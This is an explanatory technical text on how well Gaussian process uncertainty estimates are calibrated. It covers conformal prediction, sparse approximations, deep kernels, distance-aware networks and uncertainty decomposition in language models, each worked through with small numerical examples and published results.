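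Both papers used squared exponential kernels fitted to the Boston data by maximum likelihood, yet Papadopoulos's 95% intervals had almost exactly the right coverage. The difference probably comes from details such as the number of length-scales, the share of data used for fitting, or where the optimiser started. A published coverage figure for a Gaussian process on some dataset is therefore a poor guide to another implementation's coverage, so coverage is worth measuring for the model in use.

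### Rescaling and retuning

The simplest correction is the rescaling described earlier, but using held-out cases instead of leave-one-out predictions. It multiplies every standard deviation by the root mean square of the standardized residuals.

A single factor can't correct the intervals at every level if the errors are not Gaussian. On the servo data, the 90% intervals needed to be slightly narrower and the 99% intervals much wider. Volodymyr Kuleshov and colleagues proposed a more flexible method in 2018, which Capone and colleagues describe as choosing a separate multiplier for each level. To get a 99% interval, for example, we increase the multiplier until 99% of the held-out cases fall inside their intervals. The relative widths at different inputs still come from the original model.

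Another option is to choose hyperparameters that give the intervals the desired coverage. Pion and Vazquez summarise a two-step method that Acharki and colleagues proposed in 2023. It first tunes the hyperparameters until the leave-one-out intervals have the desired coverage, then adjusts the intervals at the chosen level. A 95% interval needs two separately tuned models, one for the 2.5% quantile and one for the 97.5% quantile. In *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees*, Jaber, Blot and colleagues (2024) object that the method still relies heavily on the function being Gaussian.

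Capone and colleagues keep the mean of the original Gaussian process but take the error bars from a second one with different hyperparameters. Their upper 97.5% limit, for example, is

$$m(x) + \beta\,\sigma_\theta(x)$$

where $\sigma_\theta(x)$ is the predictive standard deviation under the new hyperparameters $\theta$. For any candidate $\theta$, they divide the held-out errors by $\sigma_\theta(x)$ and set $\beta$ to the 97.5% quantile of the results. This gives every candidate roughly the right coverage on the held-out cases. They then choose the $\theta$ that makes the limits closest to the mean, on average over the held-out inputs.

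Changing the length-scale changes where the error bars are wide, which multiplying them all by a constant cannot do. In the running example, a longer length-scale would narrow the intervals at input 2 much more than those at input 1. To get quantiles at many levels, the method fits some levels and interpolates between them. It keeps the quantiles from crossing by forcing the hyperparameters to change in one direction as the level moves away from the middle.

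Capone and colleagues prove that a new value falls below each fitted quantile with a probability within $1/(n+1)$ of the intended one, where $n$ is the number of held-out cases. With 99 cases, the probability would be off by at most one percentage point.

This guarantee is probably only approximate in small samples, because the method chooses $\theta$ to make the limits tight on the same cases it uses for calibration, and the limits may not fit future cases as well.

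### Split conformal prediction

**Conformal prediction** sets the width of an interval from the ranks of past errors, without assuming that the errors are Gaussian. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, we fit the Gaussian process to part of the data and set aside, for example, 99 other cases for calibration. For each calibration case, we compute the absolute standardized residual, which is the size of the error divided by the predictive standard deviation.

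We then sort the 99 residuals and use the 95th smallest in place of 1.96. For $n$ values, Jaber and colleagues' general rule is to take the one with rank $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up.

The proof only involves counting. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, nothing distinguishes it from them, so its residual is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 residuals. The interval contains the new value if this rank is 95 or lower, which has probability 95/100.

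Suppose the 95th smallest residual is 2.7. The 95% interval for a new measurement in the running example then widens from ±0.85 to ±1.17 at input 0.5, and from ±2.06 to ±2.83 at input 4. The intervals are still narrower near the data because the Gaussian process sets their relative widths.

The method needs at least 19 calibration cases for a finite 95% interval and at least 99 for a 99% interval. If we correct the two ends of the interval separately, we need about twice as many. Papadopoulos tested a method of this kind on the servo data with fewer than 40 calibration cases, and its 95% intervals were infinitely wide.

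### What the conformal guarantee covers

The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. With 99 calibration cases, about one set in twenty gives intervals that cover less than 91% of future cases. A larger calibration set reduces this variation.

Coverage is also averaged over inputs. In the earlier example with a quiet half and a noisy half, a single noise variance gave intervals of ±0.62 everywhere. With many calibration cases, split conformal prediction would widen them to ±0.66. Overall coverage would then be 95%, but it would be 99.9% in the quiet half and 90% in the noisy half, because correcting the average doesn't fix the intervals' relative widths.

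With noisy data, the guarantee applies to a new measurement, not to the underlying function value. Pion and Vazquez note that a guarantee for the function value is generally impossible without a noise model.

Finally, the new case must come from the same source as the calibration cases. The formal condition is **exchangeability**, which means that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. Independent random draws from the same source satisfy it. The condition generally fails when a search algorithm uses earlier results to choose its next input, or when a user calibrates between inputs 0 and 1 and then predicts at input 4.

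### Using all the data

Setting cases aside for calibration leaves fewer for fitting, which matters if we have only 200. **Full conformal prediction** uses every case for both. To decide whether a candidate value belongs in the interval at a new input, we add it to the data as if we had measured it. We then compute the leave-one-out standardized residual of every case, including the new one, and keep the candidate unless its residual is among the largest 5%.

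Papadopoulos shows that for a Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters, each signed residual is a linear function of the candidate value. The ranks can therefore change at no more than two candidate values per data point, so instead of testing infinitely many candidates, we only need to check these values and the gaps between them.

The table shows how this correction changed the intervals on Papadopoulos's four datasets. The widths are relative to those of the plain Gaussian process.

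| Dataset | Coverage, 95% | Coverage, 99% | Width, 90% | Width, 95% | Width, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 95.1% | 99.1% | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.37 |
| Car fuel consumption | 95.1% | 99.2% | 0.93 | 1.04 | 1.48 |
| Computer processors | 94.8% | 99.0% | 1.01 | 1.27 | 1.49 |
| Servo mechanism | 95.5% | 99.3% | 0.89 | 1.30 | 2.31 |

When the kernel and hyperparameters are already correct, the correction barely changes the width of the intervals. On simulated data, the 95% intervals had an average width of 1.44 with the correction and 1.45 with the plain Gaussian process.

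Papadopoulos also tried a version that ignores the predictive variance and ranks the plain errors. On the processor data, this made the 99% intervals 2.1 times as wide on average, with similar coverage. The Gaussian process's error bars were the wrong size on these data, but they still helped identify which cases were hard to predict. On the servo data, ignoring the variance made the 95% intervals slightly narrower, so the error bars there were of little use even for identifying hard cases.

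The guarantee strictly holds only if the hyperparameters depend on the new case in the same way as on every other case. Papadopoulos fitted them to the training cases and then kept them fixed, as most users would. Pion and Vazquez point out that this breaks the symmetry that the counting argument requires.

In a test of a closely related method on the six-input Hartmann function, average coverage matched the nominal level when the hyperparameters came from an independent dataset. Coverage was worse when they were fitted to the same data used for prediction, especially with only 30 points. Splitting the data restores the guarantee but can greatly reduce accuracy. With 60 points, using half to choose the hyperparameters and half to predict raised the typical error from 0.30 to 1.03. Beyond about 120 points, coverage was nearly the same with and without splitting, so in most applications it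 seems better to reuse the data and accept an approximate guarantee.

**Jackknife+** is another method that needs no separate calibration set. Jaber and colleagues adapted it to Gaussian processes and applied it to a slow simulator of clogging in the steam generators of nuclear reactors. For each training case $i$, we remove the case, compute its absolute standardized residual $R_i$, and use the remaining data to predict at the new input $x$. This gives a lower and an upper limit:

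$$m_{-i}(x) - R_i\,\sigma_{-i}(x) \quad \text{and} \quad m_{-i}(x) + R_i\,\sigma_{-i}(x)$$

Here $m_{-i}$ and $\sigma_{-i}$ are the mean and standard deviation without case $i$. With 99 training cases, the 95% interval runs from the 5th smallest lower limit to the 95th smallest upper limit.

The older jackknife method centres every interval on the prediction from the full dataset. Its coverage can be very poor if removing one case changes the predictions a lot. Jackknife+ avoids this by including those changes in the limits, but its guarantee is weaker than that of full conformal prediction. A nominal 95% jackknife+ interval is guaranteed only 90% coverage, although in practice its coverage is usually close to 95%.

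### Correcting the whole distribution

An interval at one level is not enough to calculate the probability that a function exceeds a limit. Pion and Vazquez propose two methods that correct the whole predictive distribution.

Their conformal method keeps the signs of the standardized residuals. As we raise a candidate value at the new input, its residual passes those of the training cases one at a time. Each training case gives one threshold, where the predicted probability of a value below the candidate steps up by $1/(n+1)$. These predictions are calibrated on average over datasets, under the same conditions as full conformal prediction, and take only slightly more computation than ordinary Gaussian process predictions.

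With ten data points, the staircase gives infinitely wide 95% intervals. It also has no smooth density, so it is hard to use in search algorithms that rely on Gaussian formulas.

Their other method keeps the posterior mean and standard deviation but replaces the bell curve with a **generalized normal distribution**. For a standardized residual $r$, its density is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\left(\frac{|r|}{\lambda}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

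The parameter $\lambda$ sets the width and $\beta$ sets the shape of the tails, with $\beta = 2$ for a Gaussian and smaller values for heavier tails. Pion and Vazquez fit both parameters to the leave-one-out residuals. Since a small dataset leaves the parameters uncertain, they draw many pairs from the posterior and deliberately make the intervals cautious by choosing a pair whose variance is larger than that of, for example, 90% of the draws. The method has no guarantee, because it assumes that the leave-one-out residuals resemble future ones and that the generalized normal distribution fits them.

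The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals on the six noise-free test functions. The last column is the width of the full conformal intervals relative to the plain ones.

| Function | Inputs | Plain | Full conformal | Staircase | Generalized normal | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein–Price | 2 | 88% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1.59 |
| Ackley | 4 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 95% | 0.99 |
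| Hartmann | 3 | 95% | 94% | 94% | 96% | 0.99 |
| Dixon–Price | 4 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 1.06 |
| Rosenbrock | 6 | 91% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 1.08 |
| Branin | 2 | 100% | 96% | 95% | 97% | 0.60 |

Jackknife+ had almost the same coverage and widths as full conformal prediction. All the corrections helped most where the plain intervals were worst. On the Branin function, full conformal prediction made the intervals 40% narrower, so a correction does not always widen the error bars. The conformal methods' coverage was still about two percentage points too low on four of the six functions, probably because they reused the data used to fit the hyperparameters.

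Overall predictive quality, which Pion and Vazquez measure with a rescaled version of the CRPS, improved only slightly. The generalized normal method and the plain Gaussian process scored nearly the same on five of the functions, and the score improved clearly only on Branin, from 0.49 to 0.31. The score improved less than calibration did because it depends heavily on the predictive mean, which is the same for both methods.

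### Comparing the widths

Capone and colleagues compared their method with rescaling on seven datasets. The table gives the average width of the 95% intervals and the average negative log density, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Width, plain | Width, rescaled | Width, second process | Log score, rescaled | Log score, second process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 7.4 | 1.4 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
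| Yacht | 11 | 2.3 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Car fuel consumption | 11 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Wine | 5.4 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Concrete | 11 | 2.5 | 0.93 | 1.1 | 0.72 |
| Kin8nm | 1.6 | 0.47 | 0.26 | −0.65 | −0.54 |
| Facebook comments | 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | −1.3 | 3.6 |

The second Gaussian process produced intervals 45% to 67% narrower than rescaling did, with nearly the same calibration error. But its log score was worse on the two largest datasets, and much worse on the Facebook data, probably because its narrow distributions gave some observed values extremely low probability. Capone and colleagues do not report the coverage of the 95% intervals separately, so a user who cares about rare large errors should check it before relying on the narrower intervals.

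The widths that Pion and Vazquez report for the generalized normal method are hard to reconcile with its coverage. On the Branin function, they report 95% intervals 1.91 times as wide as the plain ones, yet coverage fell from 100% to 97%. Both intervals have the same centre, so on any one dataset the wider interval must contain the narrower one. The coverage figures seem the safer guide to the method's performance.

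Papadopoulos compared full conformal prediction with four methods that set aside a quarter of the training data. In three of the four, the 99% intervals missed between 1.7% and 3.8% of cases instead of the intended 1%. The fourth, a split conformal method, avoided this problem but gave wider intervals than full conformal prediction. At the 95% level, the full conformal intervals were narrower by 32% on the Boston data, 28% on the processor data and 22% on the fuel data. Part of the difference may arise because full conformal prediction and the other four methods used different Gaussian process programs. With thousands of cases instead of a few hundred, setting some aside would reduce accuracy much less.

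## Do the error bars stay reliable with large datasets and neural networks?

Thousands of cases make calibration easier, but they also make exact Gaussian process regression slow, because the time needed to factorise the covariance matrix grows with the cube of the number of cases. Programs therefore replace the exact posterior with an approximation, which can leave the posterior mean almost unchanged but make the variance far too large or far too small.

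### A prior that vanishes away from the data

The posterior mean is a sum of kernels, one centred on each training input. The **subset of regressors** method keeps only $m$ kernels, centred on inputs $z_1, \dots, z_m$, and assumes that the function itself is a weighted sum of them. The problem becomes Bayesian linear regression with $m$ features, and the number of operations grows with $nm^2$ instead of $n^3$. With 1,000 kernels, the robot-arm problem would take roughly 44 billion instead of 15 trillion.

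Let $K_{zz}$ be the matrix of kernel values between the centres, and $k_z(x)$ the column of kernel values between $x$ and the centres. The weights have a Gaussian prior with covariance $K_{zz}^{-1}$, so the prior variance of the function at $x$ is

$$q(x, x) = k_z(x)^T K_{zz}^{-1} k_z(x)$$

This equals the signal variance at the centres but can be much smaller elsewhere. The table shows the running example with one kernel on each of the two training inputs.

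| Input | Prior variance, exact | Prior variance, subset of regressors | Posterior variance, exact | Posterior variance, subset of regressors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.087 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 0.00003 |

The posterior mean is unchanged at both inputs, but at input 4 the 95% range for the function shrinks from [−1.95, 1.97] to [−0.001, 0.022]. Both kernels are almost zero there, so every weighted sum of them is too. The model's uncertainty about the function is therefore lowest where it has no data.

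The method leaves out $k(x, x) - q(x, x)$, the variance that $f(x)$ would still have if we knew the function exactly at every centre. This is 0.030 at input 0.5 and 0.9998 at input 4. Inducing-point methods include this variance because they learn the function's values at $m$ **inducing inputs** and then use the original prior for $f(x)$ given those values. With inducing inputs at 0 and 1, this recovers the exact posterior variances.

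### Two ways to get the noise wrong

With fewer inducing inputs than measurements, some variance is also missing at the training inputs. Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen (2016), in *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations*, compared the two most influential ways of dealing with it. Let $Q$ be the matrix of values $q(x_i, x_j)$. The Fully Independent Training Conditional, or FITC, adds the missing variance to each measurement as if it were extra independent noise, so the covariance matrix of the data becomes

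$$Q + \text{diag}(K - Q) + s_n^2 I$$

The variational method computes the log marginal likelihood with $Q + s_n^2 I$, then subtracts a penalty equal to the total missing variance divided by $2s_n^2$. The result is a lower bound on the exact log marginal likelihood.

Suppose we use a single inducing input at 0.5 in the running example. The missing variance is 0.22 at each measured input. FITC adds this to the noise variance, raising it from 0.1 to 0.32, and gives a posterior variance of 0.171 at input 0.5. The variational method keeps the noise variance at 0.1 and gives 0.060. The exact value, 0.087, lies between them.

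The two methods also fit different noise levels. FITC can treat a point's distance from the curve as extra noise at that input, so it can fit a smaller $s_n^2$. On 100 data points, the exact Gaussian process fitted a noise standard deviation of 0.274. FITC with 8 inducing inputs fitted a value of almost zero, although its curve missed many of the points. The data still fell well inside the error bars.

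The variational penalty has the opposite effect, because it shrinks as the noise variance grows. With the single inducing input at 0.5, and the length-scale and signal variance fixed at 1, the exact marginal likelihood of the two measurements is highest at a noise variance of zero, while the variational bound is highest at 0.51.

Adding inducing inputs reliably helps only the variational method. Bauer and colleagues prove that adding one never makes its bound worse. They also started the variational method and FITC at the exact solution, with an inducing input on every training input. The variational method stayed there, but FITC moved several inducing inputs on top of one another. This lowered FITC's negative log marginal likelihood from the exact value of 33.9 to 28.4, so a better (lower) FITC score can mean a worse approximation.

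FITC has nevertheless often performed well in practice, and *Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2020) cites earlier findings that its predictive distribution was more accurate than that of the variational method. A user who only needs intervals for new measurements can test both methods on held-out data. FITC is a poor choice for deciding where to measure next, because its $s_n^2$ no longer measures how much of the uncertainty more data could remove.

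### Local experts

Another approach divides the data among many small Gaussian processes, called experts, and multiplies their predictive densities. For Gaussian densities, this adds their precisions (the reciprocals of their variances). A plain product counts the prior once per expert, so at input 4, two experts that know almost nothing would claim a variance of 0.5. The generalised product of experts avoids this by giving the experts weights $w_j(x)$ that sum to 1:

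$$\frac{1}{v(x)} = \sum_j \frac{w_j(x)}{v_j(x)}$$

The combined precision is now an average, so it can't exceed the highest precision of any single expert, however many experts agree. If each of two experts gets one measurement from the running example, both have a variance of 0.292 at input 0.5. Their combined variance is also 0.292, more than three times the exact value of 0.087.

*Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models* (Ong, Barucca and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a way to correct the variances of product-of-experts models. An earlier remedy multiplied all the variances by one constant that the user had to choose. The new method calculates a reduction for each expert at each test input, using the fact that each further measurement adds information but tends to add less than the one before.

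The correction brought modest gains on four synthetic functions and six datasets, lowering the average negative log density by 2.3% and a calibration error by 12.0%. The calibration error compares predicted standard deviations with the actual errors of cases with similar predictions.

### Counting the unfinished part of the calculation

Inducing points and local experts are both substitutes for a calculation that would take too long. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, instead start the exact calculation, stop early, and add the uncertainty that this leaves. Their method builds up an approximation $C_i$ to the inverse of $K + s_n^2 I$ over $i$ steps. The combined variance is

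$$k(x, x) - k_*^T C_i k_* = v(x) + k_*^T\left((K + s_n^2 I)^{-1} - C_i\right)k_*$$

The last term is the **computational uncertainty**. Calculating either term on the right by itself would require the full inverse, but their sum, on the left, needs only $C_i$. In the running example, suppose the program stops after processing the measurement at input 0.

| Input | Posterior variance | Computational uncertainty | Combined variance |
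|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.087 | 0.004 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.205 | 0.292 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.579 | 0.666 |
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 1.0000 |

The combined variance is the variance we would get from the first measurement alone, so it is never smaller than the exact posterior variance for the same hyperparameters. The computational uncertainty is largest at input 1, where the program has not yet used the measurement, and negligible at input 4, where neither measurement matters.

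A step can also process a weighted sum of many measurements. In the running example, one step using the sum of the two measurements gives the exact variance at input 0.5, because the exact prediction there weights both equally. Different weighted sums give methods closely related to the inducing-point methods, the Cholesky factorisation and conjugate gradients, a standard iterative way to solve large systems of equations.

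Each step takes about three multiplications of the covariance matrix by a vector. For the robot-arm data, 100 steps would need about 600 billion operations, which is 4% of what the exact calculation needs but much more than a small set of inducing points would need. Wenger and colleagues compared their method with the variational one on datasets of up to 57,247 training cases, using the same inducing points and hyperparameters chosen to suit the variational method. With more than a small number of inducing points, their method had lower errors and better log scores on every dataset.

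This is the most principled of these approximations, because it never underestimates the exact posterior variance. But it accounts only for the uncertainty from unfinished computation. If the kernel or noise level is wrong, finishing the computation gives the exact posterior of the wrong model.

### Infinitely wide neural networks

Many large datasets contain images or text, for which kernels based on plain distance work poorly. Neural networks do much better, and Neal's result connects them to Gaussian processes. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $H$ units:

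$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{H} a_j\, h(x; u_j)$$

Here $u_j$ contains the weights into unit $j$, and $a_j$ is its output weight. If all the weights are independent draws from a prior, and the variance of $a_j$ is $\omega^2/H$, then $f(x)$ is a sum of many small independent terms. By the central limit theorem, its distribution approaches a Gaussian as $H$ grows. The same holds jointly for any finite set of inputs, so the limit is a Gaussian process with kernel

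$$k(x, x') = \omega^2\, E\left[h(x; u)\, h(x'; u)\right]$$

For example, an infinitely wide network can use rectified linear units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With standard Gaussian weights and biases, and $\omega^2 = 2$, the prior variance at $x$ is $1 + x^2$. Given the two measurements in the running example, this network predicts 2.44 at input 4 with a posterior variance of 3.65, so the 95% range for the function is −1.31 to 6.18. Its error bars keep growing away from the data, whereas those of the squared exponential kernel level off.

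The kernel of an infinitely wide network is fixed before any data arrive, so it can't learn, for instance, that the shape of an ear matters more than the colour of the background. Practical networks are useful largely because they learn such features.

### Gaussian processes on learned features

**Deep kernel learning** combines neural networks with Gaussian processes by passing each input through a network $g$ and applying an ordinary kernel to the outputs, so the covariance of $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ is $k(g(x), g(x'))$. The network's weights become hyperparameters, and training usually maximises the marginal likelihood.

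A **Bayesian last layer** is a simpler version that treats only the network's final weights as uncertain. This is the Bayesian regression on features described earlier, with the outputs of the second-to-last layer as the features $\phi(x)$, so it is also a Gaussian process. One pass through the network then gives a prediction, with exact formulas for the epistemic and aleatoric parts of its variance, as Wang, Kawasaki and colleagues (2024) show in *Multivariate Bayesian Last Layer for Regression with Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition*.

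Both methods have the same central weakness. The Gaussian process measures distance between features, so its error bars don't reflect that an input is unfamiliar if the network maps it onto familiar features. Suppose a network leaves inputs 0 and 1 unchanged but maps input 4 to 0.5. The prediction at input 4 is then 0.776 with a posterior variance of 0.087, the same as at input 0.5. The formulas are still correct for this kernel, but the kernel makes $f(4)$ and $f(0.5)$ the same quantity.

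The posterior variance of a Bayesian last layer can fall to zero at an unfamiliar input. This happens when the features are rectified linear units and the input switches all of them off, so that $\phi(x) = 0$. The subset of regressors fails in the same way, because both models use a finite set of basis functions.

### Overfitting through the marginal likelihood

Training can make the weakness worse. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) fitted a deep kernel to 200 points with one input. An ordinary Gaussian process gave a smooth curve, but the deep kernel gave a jagged one that extrapolated wildly. It overfitted more than the same network trained without a Gaussian process. The deep kernel had made the prior correlation between almost all inputs close to 1.

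Their explanation starts from the common factor that multiplies the signal and noise variances. When this factor is at its best value, the data-fit term of the log marginal likelihood is $-n/2$ for every kernel. Any difference in log marginal likelihood between two fitted kernels must therefore come from the complexity term, which is higher when correlations are high. A network with enough weights can raise these correlations without worsening the fit.

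The inventors of deep kernel learning dispute this explanation. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, point out that the best factor itself depends on how well the kernel suits the data. Writing $\hat{C}$ for the covariance matrix before scaling, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{n}{2}\log\left(\frac{y^T \hat{C}^{-1} y}{n}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\log|\hat{C}|$$

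The first term still measures fit. If it didn't, they argue, ordinary kernels would also end up with huge length-scales and nearly straight fits. For the measurements 1.0 and −0.5 discussed earlier, raising the length-scale from 0.3 to 3 lowers the second term by 0.67 but raises the first by 1.87.

This corrects the explanation but doesn't remove the problem. A flexible network can avoid the trade-off by giving each training input a feature proportional to its measured value, including the noise. A very smooth function of that feature then fits every measurement, so both terms can be small. Wilson and colleagues present no new experiments. They accept that results depend on the details of training and suggest, for example, training the network first and then freezing it.

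Ober and colleagues' experiments on real data also support the warning. They trained networks to estimate people's ages from 23,708 photographs of faces. The objective in the table is a variational bound on the log marginal likelihood per photograph, and higher values are better. The other two columns show results on test photographs, and lower values are better. Batch size is the number of photographs used in each training step.

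| Model | Objective | Typical error | Negative log density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | | 0.40 | 48.7 |
| Deep kernel, batch size 100 | 1.03 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
| Deep kernel, batch size 200 | 1.43 | 0.34 | 10.4 |
| Plain network, averaged over sampled weights | | 0.16 | −0.39 |
| Deep kernel, averaged over sampled weights | | 0.16 | −0.42 |

Both deep kernels in the middle rows started from a trained network. The larger batches improved the objective and the typical error but made the log score much worse, which suggests overconfident error bars. Ober and colleagues conclude that deep kernels often work because the randomness of small batches limits overfitting, not because of the marginal likelihood.

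Averaging over many sampled sets of weights helped far more. But the plain network improved almost as much as the deep kernel, so most of the gain on this task came from the averaging. The Gaussian process layer added more on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where it reduced the negative log density from 1.89 to 1.11 when both models used averaging.

Bayesian last layers have a related problem. Wang and colleagues prove that maximising the marginal likelihood jointly over all the parameters gives the maximum likelihood fit. If the prior mean of the final weights is free, the marginal likelihood is highest when that mean equals the best-fitting weights and the prior variance shrinks to zero, which removes the epistemic uncertainty. They recommend fixing the prior mean or penalising extreme prior variances.

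### Preserving distances

If the trouble is that networks bring distant inputs together, we can limit how much they do so. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu et al., 2020) proposes a way to do this called SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process). SNGP replaces the network's output layer with an approximate Gaussian process and, after each training step, rescales the hidden layers' weights to limit how much each layer can stretch distances.

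An upper limit on stretching can also prevent collapse in residual networks, where each layer adds a correction $r(h)$ to its input $h$. If the correction changes by at most $a$ times the distance between two inputs, with $a$ less than 1, then the layer's outputs satisfy

$$(1 - a)\,\|h - h'\| \;\le\; \|h + r(h) - h' - r(h')\| \;\le\; (1 + a)\,\|h - h'\|$$

Suppose a network keeps inputs 0 and 1 where they are and never shrinks a distance by more than half. Input 4 then stays at least 1.5 units from input 1, and its posterior variance is at least 0.88, compared with 0.087 when the network mapped it to 0.5. But the guarantee weakens quickly with depth, because if each of ten layers can halve a distance, the whole network can shrink it by a factor of about 1,000.

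A later version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), argues that a classifier should consider an input's distance from both the training data and the boundary between classes. SNGP's class probabilities use both distances. The method needs only one network and one pass per prediction, so it takes much less computation than averaging over several networks.

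### Gaussian processes inside transformers

By 2026, SNGP had become a standard baseline for newer methods. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares SNGP with a new method in transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer splits an input into tokens, such as words or patches of an image. Its attention mechanism updates each token with a weighted average of values from all the tokens. The weights depend on how well the "query" of the token being updated matches each token's "key".

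The output of attention resembles a posterior mean. If we treat the keys as training inputs, the values as noisy measurements and the queries as test inputs, Gaussian process regression gives each token an updated value and a variance. Exact regression on $L$ tokens would require inverting an $L \times L$ matrix. Mahfoozi and colleagues instead approximate the kernel with $M$ random waves, half cosines and half sines, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to $L$.

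These waves are also a finite set of basis functions, but they don't fade with distance. Since $\cos^2 + \sin^2 = 1$, the prior variance is the same everywhere. The posterior variance can still be too small if there are too few waves, because a few measurements then determine the function everywhere. With only the waves $\cos x$ and $\sin x$, the posterior variance at input 4 in the running example would be 0.08.

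The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10, first on clean photographs and then averaged over 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at the highest severity. Calibration error is the average gap between the classifier's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. The log score is the negative log probability of the right answer.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted | Log score, clean | Log score, corrupted |
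|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 71.5% | 50.3% | 0.065 | 0.209 | 0.84 | 1.72 |
| SNGP | 72.7% | 50.8% | 0.063 | 0.207 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| Inducing-point attention | 66.5% | 44.1% | 0.025 | 0.161 | 0.95 | 1.77 |
| Random-feature attention | 75.9% | 51.4% | 0.046 | 0.160 | 0.71 | 1.61 |

SNGP was hardly better calibrated than the standard transformer here, although it roughly halved the calibration error on two other image datasets. A single comparison on fairly small networks, run by the developers of a competing method, isn't enough to dismiss SNGP, but it provides no evidence that preserving distances keeps a transformer calibrated on corrupted images.

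Random-feature attention did better, but its calibration error still more than tripled on corrupted data. A simpler correction, dividing the standard transformer's outputs by a fitted constant, also beat it on one text dataset (newsgroup posts), with a log score of 1.22 compared with 1.32.

The attention variance also means something different from $v(x)$ in ordinary regression, because the "training inputs" are the other tokens in the same image. When Mahfoozi and colleagues added noise to 12 of an image's 256 patches, the variance rose mainly around those patches. The variance can therefore locate a patch that doesn't fit its surroundings, but it doesn't directly measure how far the whole image is from the images used for training.

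### Splitting a language model's uncertainty

Large language models can also do regression and classification from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Some researchers think this approximates Bayesian inference, but we have no kernel or posterior from which to calculate the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, estimate it by adding an imagined input to the prompt. The model generates answers for that input, and they average the uncertainty that remains about the real question over those answers. If the model is Bayesian, this average can't be lower than the aleatoric uncertainty, so the drop from the original uncertainty is at most the epistemic part.

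We can check how tight this limit is in a Gaussian process by imagining one new measurement at the test input, which would reduce the predictive variance by $v^2/(v + s_n^2)$.

| Input | Predictive variance | After one imagined measurement | Estimated epistemic part | True epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.041 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 1.100 | 0.191 | 0.909 | 0.9998 |

The estimate captures 91% of the epistemic variance far from the data but less than half near the data. This makes it useful for finding unfamiliar inputs, but it understates the value of taking more measurements close to existing ones.

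Language models aren't exactly Bayesian. For example, their predictions change when the examples in the prompt are reordered. Jayasekera and colleagues average the predictions over several orders and discard imagined examples that shift the prediction too much. They acknowledge that these steps don't guarantee Bayesian behaviour.

They tested the split on a game in which a language model repeatedly chooses one of five buttons with different chances of a reward. One version explored buttons with high epistemic variance, and the other explored buttons with high total variance. Regret is the average reward lost by not always choosing the best button. In the worst 30% of runs, the epistemic version had lower regret in all six settings (0.092 versus 0.199 in one of them). Averaged over all runs, its regret was lower in four settings. A standard algorithm without a language model still had lower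 worst-case regret than the epistemic version in five settings.

In a second test, the language model answered yes-or-no questions, some from the same dataset as the examples in its prompt and some from a different one. The score is the probability that a question from the different dataset gets a higher uncertainty than one from the same dataset, so guessing would score 0.5. Epistemic uncertainty scored higher than total uncertainty in four of six pairings of datasets and reached 0.78 at best. In three of the six, epistemic uncertainty scored below 0.5, so it tended to be lower for the unfamiliar questions.

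## Can the variance tell when a learned model should not be trusted?

Whether to rely on a prediction depends on its uncertainty, on how much harm an error would do, and on what we could do instead, such as taking a measurement or running a slow simulation, so ranking inputs by uncertainty is not enough. If we can put numbers on the harm from an error and the resources the alternative requires, we can use the predictive variance to decide when to **defer**, that is, to use the alternative instead of the prediction.

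### Costs and limits

In decision theory, a loss function gives the cost of predicting one value when another is true. The approach in *Regression* is to choose the prediction with the lowest average loss under the predictive distribution. For squared error this is the posterior mean, and its expected loss for a new measurement is the predictive variance. If deferring has a fixed cost $c$ on the same scale, we should defer when

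$$v(x) + s_n^2 > c$$

If deferring incurs a loss of 0.5, we would accept the prediction at input 0.5 in the running example, where the expected loss is 0.19, and defer at input 4, where it is 1.10. We would accept the prediction at every input between −0.71 and 1.71, and so rely on the model up to 0.71 units beyond the outermost measurements.

This rule assumes that deferring removes the whole error, but a noisy measurement of the function removes only part of it. If we want the function value itself, the expected loss is $v$ before the measurement and $v s_n^2/(v + s_n^2)$ after it. The measurement reduces the expected loss by 0.04 at input 0.5 and by 0.91 at input 4. If we count each measurement as a loss of 0.06, we should not measure at input 0.5, even though the expected loss there, 0.087, is higher.

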